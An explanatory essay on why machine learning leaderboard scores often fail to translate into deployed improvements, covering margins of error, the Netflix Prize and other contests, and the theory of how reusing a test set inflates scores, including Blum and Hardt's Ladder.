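# Why leaderboard gains often fail to become deployed improvements

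## What a leaderboard score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which machine learning researchers use to compare methods or models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of those methods by their benchmark score. The practice took hold in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted to know whether the artificial intelligence projects it funded were making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that DARPA's approach was to publish the data for one concrete problem, let research groups build systems for it, and measure every system on examples its builders had not seen. Most of machine learning now works this way, and a new method generally has to beat the best existing score before other researchers take much notice.

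*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) notes that companies often consult these rankings too when choosing a model. But companies want a deployed improvement, meaning a change to a system in use that makes the desired outcome better after accounting for the change's expense and other drawbacks. A higher score is evidence of such an improvement only if several other things are true.

### How a benchmark works

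MNIST is an old and very simple benchmark in which a program must name the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Its designers divided the images into training data, from which a program learns, and a test set, used only for scoring. A metric turns the program's answers into a number. The metric here is accuracy, the share of test images that the program labels correctly, and the leaderboard sorts programs by it. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so MNIST no longer separates one good method from another.

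Language models learn from enormous crawls of web text, which has blurred the line between training data and test data. If a model's training data included test questions or their answers, the result is contamination, and outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. The problem is older than language models. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation, Liao, Taori and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a standard image benchmark, had duplicates in its training set. Scores fell by as much as 14% in relative terms when researchers removed the duplicates. Some newer leaderboards don't use fixed answers. On an "arena" leaderboard, visitors vote on the models' outputs, and the ranking aggregates the votes.

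A test set also loses value when people look at it too often. Someone who tries two hundred variants of a method and keeps the one with the best test score has partly selected for luck on those particular examples. This is adaptive overfitting: score inflation that arises when people choose or tune methods using earlier scores on the same test set. Contest organisers guard against it by splitting the test set in two. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, describe how Kaggle, the most widely used contest platform, does this. Kaggle shuffles both parts together and releases the whole test set without its labels, so contestants should not know which examples belong to which part. They submit predictions for everything. The server scores both parts but shows only one score during the contest, on the public leaderboard. The other part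 determines the private leaderboard, which Kaggle reveals at the end and which decides the winner. (The Netflix Prize, a film-rating contest that opened in 2006, had a similar arrangement, with a visible "quiz" score and a test score known only to Netflix, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*.)

Many research benchmarks keep none of their test data private. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that statisticians would have locked the test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet.

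### From a higher score to a better system

Liao and colleagues draw the reasoning behind benchmarks as a chain that runs from a new idea, through a test score and a comparison with older methods, to progress on real applications. They sort the ways it breaks into failures of internal validity, which occur inside a single benchmark, and failures of external validity, which occur between the benchmark and other problems. Their chain ends with performance on the real problem. For a deployed improvement one has to add money and people, which gives five steps:

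1. The score reflects the method's true performance on data of that kind.
2. The performance carries over to the new data that the system meets in use.
3. The metric tracks the outcome people want.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of building and running the method.
5. People adopt the system and use it as intended.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general logic as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. A leaderboard supplies M, but the assumptions need their own evidence, and bolder inferences require more of them. Their uncertainty also compounds. If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. The 80% figure is invented, and real steps are unlikely to be independent, but the arithmetic shows why a chain of individually plausible steps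 can still be unlikely to hold.

A score on any finite test can differ from true performance by chance, just as a pupil who guesses on a ten-question true-or-false quiz will sometimes get eight right. Contamination, adaptive overfitting and inconsistent scoring add to the error. Machine translation researchers long relied on BLEU, which measures the overlap between a program's translation and a human one. Liao and colleagues report that unstated choices in computing BLEU can change the result by as much as 1.8 points, while only 0.14 points separated first place from second on one translation leaderboard.

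A system may do worse in use than on a test because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was tested on and the data it is used on. Similarly, someone who passed a driving test in a flat, dry town may do badly on an icy mountain road. A hospital that needs 95% accuracy needs that figure to hold in use, but a buyer choosing the better of two models only needs their order to hold, which is a weaker requirement. Hardt argues that in image classification, the order of models has carried over to other datasets far better than their accuracies have.

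A call centre that rewards short calls will get them, but some will be short because the agent hung up on a customer with a hard problem. Call length is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome people want. Nearly every benchmark metric is a proxy. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a policymaker may use the ranking on WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark, to pick a model only if the benchmark's scores reflect the consequences of the decisions that will rest on the forecasts. A model can have a smaller average error than another and still be worse at predicting the storms that make a city evacuate.

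Combining many tests into one score can also hide a model's weakness at the task a buyer cares about. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the overall index kept by the research group Epoch AI with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering part of the index, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A software firm that bought by overall rank would therefore have bought the model that scored lower on software engineering. A broad index may also fail to measure the work a buyer needs done. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest some reasons for such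 gaps in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Benchmark designers often calibrate difficulty against earlier models instead of people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train toward the test. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. Poor construct validity is especially troublesome when that property is safety.

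A model can top a leaderboard and still not be worth its cost, which leaderboards often leave out. The leading entry is often an ensemble, a method that combines the predictions of several models, and someone has to build, run and maintain every part of it. Amatriain recounts in *Big & Personal* that Netflix decided against using its own prize-winning ensemble partly for this reason. When Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers about language-model leaderboards, seven said they wanted information about cost but did not get it.

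A higher-scoring model improves nothing in deployment if people don't use it. The same interviews suggest that adoption can follow rank only loosely. Five of the eight researchers had little or no awareness of language-model leaderboards, and seven chose their models mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other peers. Those who knew the rankings distrusted them but still used them as a rough guide. Eight people recruited largely through one Canadian university are weak evidence about industry, but they were computer scientists, a group one would expect to be unusually aware of such rankings.

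Competition can make both the score and the metric less reliable. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Contestants can tune to the test examples until the score overstates true performance, or they can raise true performance on a metric that no longer tracks the outcome. The law doesn't predict the size of these effects, so they have to be measured for each score. Hardt, who accepts nearly all the standard complaints and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", also points out that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supported real improvements for almost a decade under fierce competition.

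### How large a lead has to be

Chance is the one threat to a score that a reader can often estimate with a pocket calculator. Suppose a model would solve a share p of all tasks of some kind, and a benchmark contains n of them, drawn at random. Each task contributes a 1 or a 0. The variance of one such result is p(1−p), averaging n independent results divides it by n, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the score and p:

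√(p(1−p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. For a model that scores 80% on 500 pass/fail tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 0.018, and the margin is about ±3.5 points. (Miller gives a more general formula for tasks with partial credit.) SWE-bench Verified, a much-cited set of software repair tasks, is this size. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, a margin of ±1 point at the same accuracy would take more than 6,000 tasks.

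Suppose a second model scores 82%. If the two models had taken separate tests, the variances of their scores would add, and the margin on the difference would be about ±4.9 points, so chance could easily produce a two-point lead.

Both models usually face the same tasks, which makes their scores easier to compare. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. That explanation is ruled out if both students took the same exam. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). When the two models tend to fail the same tasks, the covariance is large, which reduces this variance.

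When tasks are scored right or wrong, only those on which two models disagree affect the gap between their scores. A two-point lead on 500 tasks is a net lead of ten tasks. If the models disagree on 80 tasks and the leader wins those 45 to 35, the margin of error on the gap is about ±3.5 points, so the lead could be luck. If they disagree on only 20 and the leader wins 15 to 5, the margin shrinks to ±1.7 points, which is smaller than the lead. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that most benchmarks are closer to the first case, with the standard error of the gap roughly equal to that of a single score. Testing the two models on separate sets of tasks would make it √2 times larger.

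Running each model several times makes a comparison more precise, because some of the noise comes from a language model giving different answers to the same question. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable under the crudest analysis. Comparing them task by task lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

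Published margins can also be too narrow. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with this structure, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing from the same year that found the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small. With that correction, a published margin of ±3.5 would become ±5.8 to ±8.8.

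Top leaderboard scores are often close enough for the margin of error to matter. In September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on professional office tasks at 75.5% (±4.7 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 second at 73.5% (±4.9 points). Those figures alone don't show which model is better at the tasks, though a task-by-task comparison might. A larger test would reduce only the error due to chance. If the answers were in the training data, the score would still be wrong, however many questions the test had.

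### Which evidence reaches which step

Most published results come from offline evaluation, which scores a method on stored data with no users involved. Its counterpart, the A/B test, randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares outcomes. Several other kinds of evidence fall between these two, but none covers in detail every step from a leaderboard score to a deployed improvement.

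| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports of contests | Whether the gain was worth its cost to the sponsor, and whether the sponsor used the winning method | How typical the case is |
| Theory of test reuse | How far a score can drift from true performance after many looks at one test set | How far scores drift in practice |
| Replications on new data | True performance, and carry-over to fresh examples | Whether the metric matters to anyone |
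| Audits of language-model leaderboards | Whether contamination, faulty questions or selective reporting inflate scores | Whether an honest score would predict usefulness |
| Expert review | Whether work that passes the automatic test is work a professional would accept | Cost, and what ordinary users do |
| Trials with users | The wanted outcome itself, including adoption | Which step failed, if no gain appears |
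| Cost analyses | Whether a given gain pays for itself | Whether the gain was real |

When a model does worse on a newly collected test set, the cause could be adaptive overfitting, or the new examples could differ in kind from the old ones. Roelofs and colleagues note how hard it is to distinguish the two. Kaggle's data mostly avoid this problem because the public and private halves of a test set usually come from one shuffled pool, so a gap between scores on them is mostly overfitting or chance. An A/B test that finds no benefit from a higher-scoring model is good evidence against deploying that model, but its headline result doesn't show why there was no benefit. The model's lead may have been noise, the metric may have been the wrong one, or users may have ignored the new feature.

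## Contests whose winning entries were, or were not, put to use

After paying for a winning method, contest sponsors must decide whether to run it, a decision that most readers of a leaderboard can put off. Netflix's decision is the best documented, and people often retell it wrongly.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its recommendation program, Cinematch, predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009) write in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* that Netflix's researchers were curious about the many rival techniques in the scholarly literature. Academics had tried those techniques on a few million ratings, but Netflix had about a billion. Its small team would have needed a long time to test them all at that scale, so the chief executive, Reed Hastings, suggested a contest.

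It opened on 2 October 2006 and offered $1 million for predictions with an error at least 10% below Cinematch's. The measure was root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ is a predicted rating, rᵢ is the rating the customer gave, and N is the number of ratings. Because the errors are squared, one prediction that is two stars off adds as much to the sum as four predictions that are one star off. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the hidden test set. To win Netflix's million-dollar prize, an entry had to score 0.8572 or less, an improvement of slightly less than a tenth of a star.

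The contest data covered 480,189 customers and 17,770 films. The 100 million published ratings covered only 1.2% of the roughly 8.5 billion possible customer-film pairs, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012). Netflix held back another 2.8 million recent ratings and split them at random into a quiz set, used for the public leaderboard, and a test set, used to decide the prize. Predicting each film's average rating would have scored 1.0540 on the quiz set, against 0.9514 for Cinematch. The target therefore required an improvement on Cinematch about as large as Cinematch's own improvement on those averages.

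Much of the early progress came from matrix factorization, which describes each film and each customer with a short list of numbers. One number might capture how far a film leans towards comedy, and the matching number in a customer's list how much they like comedy. Multiplying each pair and adding up the products gives a predicted rating. An algorithm searches for values that reproduce the known ratings, so nobody chooses what the numbers stand for. A contestant known as Simon Funk published a simple way to do this, and his version scored 0.8914 on the quiz set. Other teams had success with the restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses a customer's ratings into a layer of hidden units and predicts the missing ratings from that layer.

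Contestants blended their methods because different methods make different mistakes. Bell and colleagues found that matrix factorization was bad at spotting strong ties among a few closely related films, such as the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, while a method that looks up similar films handled those ties well but ignored much of a customer's other history. In a linear blend, the final prediction is a weighted sum of the separate predictions, and a regression sets the weights.

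Robert Bell, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky, who had begun the contest together at AT&T Labs, won the first annual Progress Prize of $50,000 in October 2007. Their blend of 107 sets of predictions beat Cinematch by 8.43%, compared with 8.38% for their nearest rival. They reported more than 2,000 hours of work but doubted that they had needed all 107 sets. In a passage from their 2007 report, reproduced in *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), they explain that they used them all mainly because the sets had accumulated over the year. A blend of three results scored 0.8793, and one of eleven beat Cinematch by 8%.

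Closing the remaining gap to 10% took almost two more years. Bell, Koren and Volinsky joined two other teams to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, and their final blend drew on about 820 sets of predictions. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) report in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that the team trained 34 separate models for each of ten predictors, and chose that number because their computing cluster had 34 machines.

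Netflix (2009) announced that the winning entry had arrived on 26 July 2009, 24 minutes before the contest closed. Twenty minutes later a rival coalition, The Ensemble, submitted an entry with an error of 0.8553 on the quiz set, slightly lower than the winners' 0.8554. On the test set, the two teams' errors differed only in the fifth decimal place. The rules counted four, so both teams scored 0.8567 and the earlier entry won the tie.

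The final winners' improvement in rating prediction was real, whatever went wrong between the winning score and Netflix's website. Their score rested on hundreds of predictors and years of leaderboard feedback, but the test set shows almost no overfitting. Their RMSE was 0.0013 worse on the test set than on the quiz set, but Cinematch's was also 0.0011 worse, so most of the gap came from the test ratings being slightly harder to predict. That leaves 0.0002 of possible overfitting in a total gain of about 0.096. In *bellkor ensemble for recommendations* (2007), a blogger who felt "a little queasy" about the 107-part blend had predicted a badly inflated score. Töscher and colleagues had also worried about overfitting and shrank their blend's weights towards zero, which cut its effective number of free weights from 820 to about 521.

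### What Netflix deployed

Netflix used two of the main components from its contest but left out the final ensemble, although people often say it never used the results.

After the 2007 Progress Prize, Netflix's engineers looked at the two strongest methods in the winning blend. Amatriain reports that matrix factorization alone scored 0.8914, a restricted Boltzmann machine alone scored 0.8990, and a linear blend of the two scored about 0.88. The engineers had to rework both methods because contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and because they could not adapt as members added new ratings. By September 2009 the company was announcing that members already benefited from contestants' work, and both methods were still in its recommendation system when Amatriain wrote in 2013.

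The rows below show how much of the contest's gain those two methods supplied, using quiz-set scores throughout. Amatriain doesn't say which data split the three scores come from, but the figure for matrix factorization is the same as Funk's quiz score, so the quiz set is a reasonable guess.

| Entry | RMSE on the quiz set | Improvement on Cinematch | Share of the final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | – | – |
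| Restricted Boltzmann machine alone | 0.8990 | 5.5% | 55% |
| Matrix factorization alone | 0.8914 | 6.3% | 63% |
| The two blended, which Netflix deployed | about 0.88 | 7.5% | 74% |
| Blend of 11 results, 2007 | about 0.875 | 8% | 79% |
| Blend of 107 results, 2007 | 0.8712 | 8.4% | 84% |
| Final winning ensemble, 2009 | 0.8554 | 10.1% | 100% |

The two models in the deployed blend delivered (0.9514 − 0.88) / (0.9514 − 0.8554), or 74%, of the measured gain, and hundreds more models delivered the rest. If the 0.88 was instead a test-set score, the baseline becomes 0.9525, the winner's score becomes 0.8567 and the share becomes 76%. Rounding matters more than the choice of split, because a score reported as 0.88 could be anything from 0.875 to 0.885, which puts the share between about 69% and 81% across the two splits.

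These are shares of a reduction in error on contest data. Nobody has published the error of the live system, which trained on far more ratings. A cut in RMSE also may not bring a proportional benefit to someone looking for a film.

### Why Netflix left out the rest

Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explained in *Netflix Recommendations* that Netflix had tested some of the newer methods on stored data, and that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of deploying them. By the contest's figures, the full ensemble would have cut RMSE by 0.025 of a star more than the two-model blend.

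Trimming the ensemble would have saved less work than one might hope. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 of their results were enough to pass the 10% line, but 11 of those were themselves blends, so an engineer would also have had to build and run the predictors that fed them. There was also little reason to expect a larger gain later, because people rate films inconsistently and no program can predict the random part of a rating. Feuerverger and colleagues judge that a 10% improvement was close to the best anyone could achieve on this data.

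The other reason was that Netflix's business had changed. It launched streaming in 2007, a year into the contest. A DVD customer picked films to watch days later, chose carefully because an exchange took more than a day, and gave Netflix no feedback while watching. A streaming customer wants something to watch now, can sample several titles and drop the dull ones, and leaves a record of what was watched to the end. Predicted ratings became one ingredient among many. Amatriain describes a basic version of the new ranking formula:

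score(u, v) = w₁ × p(v) + w₂ × r(u, v) + b

In this formula, p(v) is the popularity of video v, r(u, v) is the rating the system predicts user u would give it, and b is a constant. The system learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from what members play. The contest had improved only r. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that Netflix still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings in 2015, but had found much better ways to help people choose than focusing only on high predicted ratings. By then, Netflix judged changes to its recommendations largely through A/B tests of whether members kept watching and subscribing.

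If engineering cost was the only obstacle, cheaper computing and better tools would eventually have made the ensemble worth running, but even a free ensemble would have done little good if the metric had stopped mattering. Netflix's accounts don't separate the two reasons or give an estimate of the engineering cost, and the company's staff published them a few years after the fact. Because Netflix describes only an offline evaluation of the newer methods, it remains unknown whether members would have noticed the last quarter of the gain.

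Hastings had sounded far more enthusiastic in September 2009. *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (Copeland, 2009) reports that Hastings thought Netflix had got much more than its money's worth and estimated that the winning approach should make recommendations twice as good. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reports Netflix's claim that the 10.06% gain meant twice as much customer satisfaction. The doubling was a forecast about a system that Netflix then chose not to build. Neither article describes a measurement to support it, and the definition of RMSE does not imply that a 10% cut in error doubles satisfaction.

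He may still have been right that the prize was a bargain, even though the winning entry wasn't worth running. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* quotes him as saying that, counting everyone's hours, Netflix was "getting Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour". The 2007 winners earned up to $25 an hour from their $50,000 prize, but his figure includes the thousands of teams that Netflix never paid. The company got two working methods, a great deal of publicity and a fairly good idea of how accurate rating prediction could become. Other companies also benefited, including the internet radio service Pandora, which adopted some of the contest's ideas before it ended.

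On the day it awarded the prize, Netflix announced a second $1 million contest, to predict the tastes of members who rarely rate films, using data such as their ages and ZIP codes. Feuerverger and colleagues say that Netflix cancelled it for fear of legal consequences, after researchers argued that someone could identify individual customers in the supposedly anonymous ratings.

### Contests in medicine and physics

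The Heritage Health Prize offered $3 million for an algorithm that could predict how many days a patient would spend in hospital in a given year. Its sponsor, the Californian care provider Heritage Provider Network, hoped to use such predictions to reach patients before they needed a hospital bed. Bisnow's *Tech Ending Hospital Stays?* counts 1,659 teams and more than 35,000 entries. No team met Heritage's accuracy benchmark. Heritage gave $500,000 to the team that came closest, POWERDOT, in June 2013, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Trying to Solve Preventable Readmissions with Predictive Analytics* (2013).

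Finishing first on a leaderboard shows only that an entry outperformed the others. The winning Netflix entry met the sponsor's target but proved too expensive for the improvement it offered. In the Heritage Health Prize, POWERDOT beat more than 1,600 teams but missed the target. Heritage concluded that the data were part of the problem, and in Heritage Provider Network's *$3million Heritage Health Prize Challenge Continues*, its president, Richard Merkin, promised the leading teams a broader data set and another attempt. It is unclear whether any doctor ever used POWERDOT's predictions.

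The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, designed its contest differently. Entrants had to predict health events among Medicare patients, and the agency wanted tools for "potential use" in trials of new ways to pay for care, according to Fowler and Gerber (2021), in *Lessons Learned from the CMS Artificial Intelligence Health Outcomes Challenge*. Family doctors served as judges. About 40% of the score depended on how the tool worked with clinicians, according to AAFP's *CMS Names Winners of AI Health Outcomes Challenge*. ClosedLoop.ai won the $1 million prize in April 2021. Scoring usability addresses part of the adoption problem during the contest, but a judge's opinion of a tool is still a proxy for how clinicians use it in practice. Here too, the winner's later use in Medicare is hard to establish.

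In 2014, physicists ran a contest for programs that could pick out signs of the Higgs boson in simulated data from the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Gábor Melis won with the highest score, using an average of 70 neural networks. The organisers gave a separate award for the method most useful to the experiment, taking simplicity and computing demands into account. It went to Tianqi Chen and Tong He, who had finished outside the top three. Their program, XGBoost, which builds its predictions from many small decision trees, became one of the most widely used tools in machine learning.

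### AlexNet and AlphaFold

Some contest wins have changed practice quickly. In the 2012 ImageNet challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network now known as AlexNet, which missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to similar networks. In 2013 Google bought the three researchers' company and launched a photo search using such networks. Google engineer Chuck Rosenberg reported that, on the company's own test photographs, the networks had twice the average precision of the other approaches it had tried.

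AlphaFold, from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), won CASP14, a 2020 contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Laboratories had worked out the shapes but not yet published them, so entrants could not tune their methods to the answers. AlphaFold's typical error along a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind released the code in 2021 and, by 2022, had worked with a European research institute to publish predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which biologists now consult routinely.

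The size of the gain is the most obvious difference from Netflix. AlexNet's error was 42% below the runner-up's, and AlphaFold's was about 65% below. Netflix already had the two-model blend, and adopting the full ensemble would have cut its error by only about another 3%. A 3% gain is worth having only if it takes little money or work to adopt, while a 42% gain can justify a great deal of new hardware and retraining.

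Simplicity is a less convincing explanation for why some winning entries were used. AlexNet's winning entry was an ensemble of seven networks. A single network had an error rate of about 18.2%, which accounted for roughly three quarters of the lead over the runner-up, much as two models accounted for three quarters of the Netflix gain. AlexNet stood out because even its single network was far ahead of everything else. AlphaFold was complex, but its users didn't have to deal with that complexity. DeepMind built it and computed the published structures, so a biologist only has to download a file. Netflix, by contrast, would have had to keep hundreds of models running and up to date as members added millions of ratings a day.

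The contests also differed in how well the metric matched the need, though the differences were less clear-cut than most accounts suggest. Many biologists wanted protein structures, so more accurate predictions were useful to them almost unchanged, although for those who wanted a new drug, the predictions were only a proxy. ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog, were hardly what people search for in their holiday photographs, but the method worked on other images once engineers had retrained it. Netflix's metric matched the need fairly well in 2006 but poorly by 2009.

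These comparisons also depend on what counts as putting a winner to use, and a fair count would have to apply one standard to every contest. Google trained its own networks along AlexNet's lines, but hardly anyone now runs the 2012 original. If adopting a winner's ideas counts as use, the Netflix Prize was at least a partial success, since matrix factorization went into service at Netflix and became a standard technique for recommendation. Under the stricter standard of running the submitted entry, AlexNet looks much more like the Netflix ensemble than its reputation suggests.

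### Why these stories give no failure rate

These cases can't show what percentage of winning entries are put to use, because contests don't enter the literature at random. A company that pays $1 million and shelves the result, or a program that wins its makers a Nobel Prize, makes a better story than a contest that gave a bank slightly better fraud detection. Retelling also simplifies the stories. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* reports that Netflix used the earlier code, but the headline omits this.

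A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose sponsors used the winning entry in 900 of 1,000 contests and shelved it in the other 100. If writers retell one in five of the shelved cases and one in fifty of the others, the literature will contain 20 stories of failure and 18 of success. A reader would conclude that more than half of winning entries go unused, when the true figure is 10%. Different retelling rates could also hide a high failure rate, especially if sponsors keep quiet about winners they never used.

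A case report can establish that a mechanism exists. The Netflix contest shows that a real, well-measured gain can be too small to justify the engineering work needed to deploy it, and that a metric can stop fitting a business's needs while contestants are still improving on it. To learn how often either happens, researchers would have to list a platform's contests before knowing their outcomes, then ask every sponsor a few years later which system it was using.

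## How reusing a test set can inflate scores, in theory

The Netflix winners tuned their entry against a public leaderboard for almost three years, yet it did almost as well on the hidden test ratings. That outcome wasn't mathematically guaranteed, because someone who sees enough scores from one test set can build an entry that does well on it and is useless on anything else. Mathematicians have worked out how large this inflation can get. Their results cover only the first step towards a deployed improvement, which is whether a score reflects true performance on data of the same kind.

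### Picking the best of several methods

If a researcher chooses k methods, tests them all on the same n examples and reports the best score, that score will usually be partly due to luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who overestimated the prize's value most. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), researchers understand the curse well in genetics and clinical trials but have largely ignored it when evaluating language models. A company benefits from the curse when it privately tests several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes, and publishes only the best.

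Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, limit the possible damage with two standard results. Hoeffding's inequality caps the chance that a single score is off by more than ε at 2exp(−2ε²n). With k methods, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

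ε = √( ln(40k) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test examples, ε is 1.4 percentage points for a single method, 2.3 points for a thousand methods and 3.0 points for a million. The inflation grows like √(log k / n), and the logarithm grows slowly, so trying many methods adds little inflation when the test set is large. With only 100 examples, however, ε for a thousand methods is 23 points.

These figures are upper limits. If one method is far better than the rest, it will usually win without luck, and its score will be close to its true performance. Inflation is greatest when many methods are about equally good, as they often are near the top of a leaderboard.

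### Why feedback makes it worse

The formula assumes that the researcher chose all k methods before seeing any scores. Most people look at a score, change something and submit again, so their final method depends on the test set. In that case, k has to include every method they might have ended up with if the scores had been different, not just the methods they submitted.

A test with n examples has n + 1 possible scores, so k scores can form up to (n + 1)ᵏ different sequences. Each sequence could lead to a different final method. Substituting that number for k in the formula changes ln k to k × ln(n + 1), which raises the ceiling to roughly √(k log n / n).

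One might hope that this ceiling is high only because the counting is crude. Blum and Hardt showed otherwise with an attack that inflates a score by an amount of order √(k/n). Imagine a test of n yes/no questions whose correct answers were decided by coin flips, so that nobody can expect to get more than 50% on new questions of the same kind. The attacker does the following:

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random.
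2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. Throw away the sheets that scored below 50%.
4. Answer each question the way most of the remaining sheets answered it, and submit the result.

In a slightly stronger version, the attacker also keeps the sheets that score below 50% and reverses every answer on them, so a sheet with 49.5% of its answers right becomes one with 50.5% right.

When 1,000 answer sheets are filled in at random for a test of 10,000 questions, the scores average 50%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Even without any use of feedback, the winner's curse typically puts the best sheet at about 51.6%, or 3.2 standard errors above the average.

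The vote does much better. After flipping, the average sheet scores about 0.4 points above 50%, so on any given question it is right with probability 0.504. That edge is tiny, but the sheets' errors are nearly independent of one another, and the attacker has a thousand of them. On a typical question about 504 sheets vote for the right answer, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. In general,

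accuracy of the vote ≈ Φ( √(2k/(πn)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The true accuracy is still 50%, both for the best single sheet and for the vote, because random answers to old questions carry no information about new ones.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
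| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

When k is small compared with n, the vote inflates the score by about a third of √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double the inflation. Blum and Hardt's original version, which throws away the bad sheets, would score about 57% with 1,000 submissions. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give more weight to sheets whose scores were further from average, which would raise the vote's score to about 62%.

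Contest platforms commonly hide which labels determine the public leaderboard and round the scores, but neither precaution stops the attack. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000, since the vote becomes more accurate than chance on those labels and stays at 50% on the others. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but the attack works even when reported scores are off by up to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, so rounding would have to be much coarser to help.

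Honest contestants do something similar to submitting random answer sheets when they keep the models that scored well and average them into an ensemble. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains the problem using a related one in statistics, Freedman's paradox. An analyst picks the variables that look promising in a data set, fits a model to the same data using only those variables, and runs a standard significance test. The test can come out strongly positive even if every variable is noise, because it doesn't account for how the analyst chose them.

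### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is a leaderboard that gives less away. Their algorithm, the Ladder, needs a step size η, such as one percentage point, and works as follows:

1. Compute the new submission's score, but keep it secret.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

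If the best score is 80% and the step is one point, submissions that score 45% and 80.6% both get the reply "80%", while one that scores 81.3% gets "81%". An attacker can no longer sort a thousand random submissions into good and bad ones, because nearly all of them get the same reply.

The proof again counts possible histories. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published best can rise by a full step η only about 1/η times. A list of which submissions raised the best score, with the new values, records the whole history. That list takes roughly (1/η) × log(k/η) bits, compared with k × log n for an ordinary leaderboard. The error due to luck is therefore about √(log(k/η) / (ηn)), and rounding adds an error of about η. A smaller step reduces the rounding error but reveals more information, which increases the error due to luck. The two errors balance when η is about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and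 the total error is of the same order.

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt narrowed the gap by adding noise, which improves the n^(−1/3) in the bound to n^(−2/5). He also showed that any further improvement would mean progress on a more general problem that researchers had been stuck on for years.

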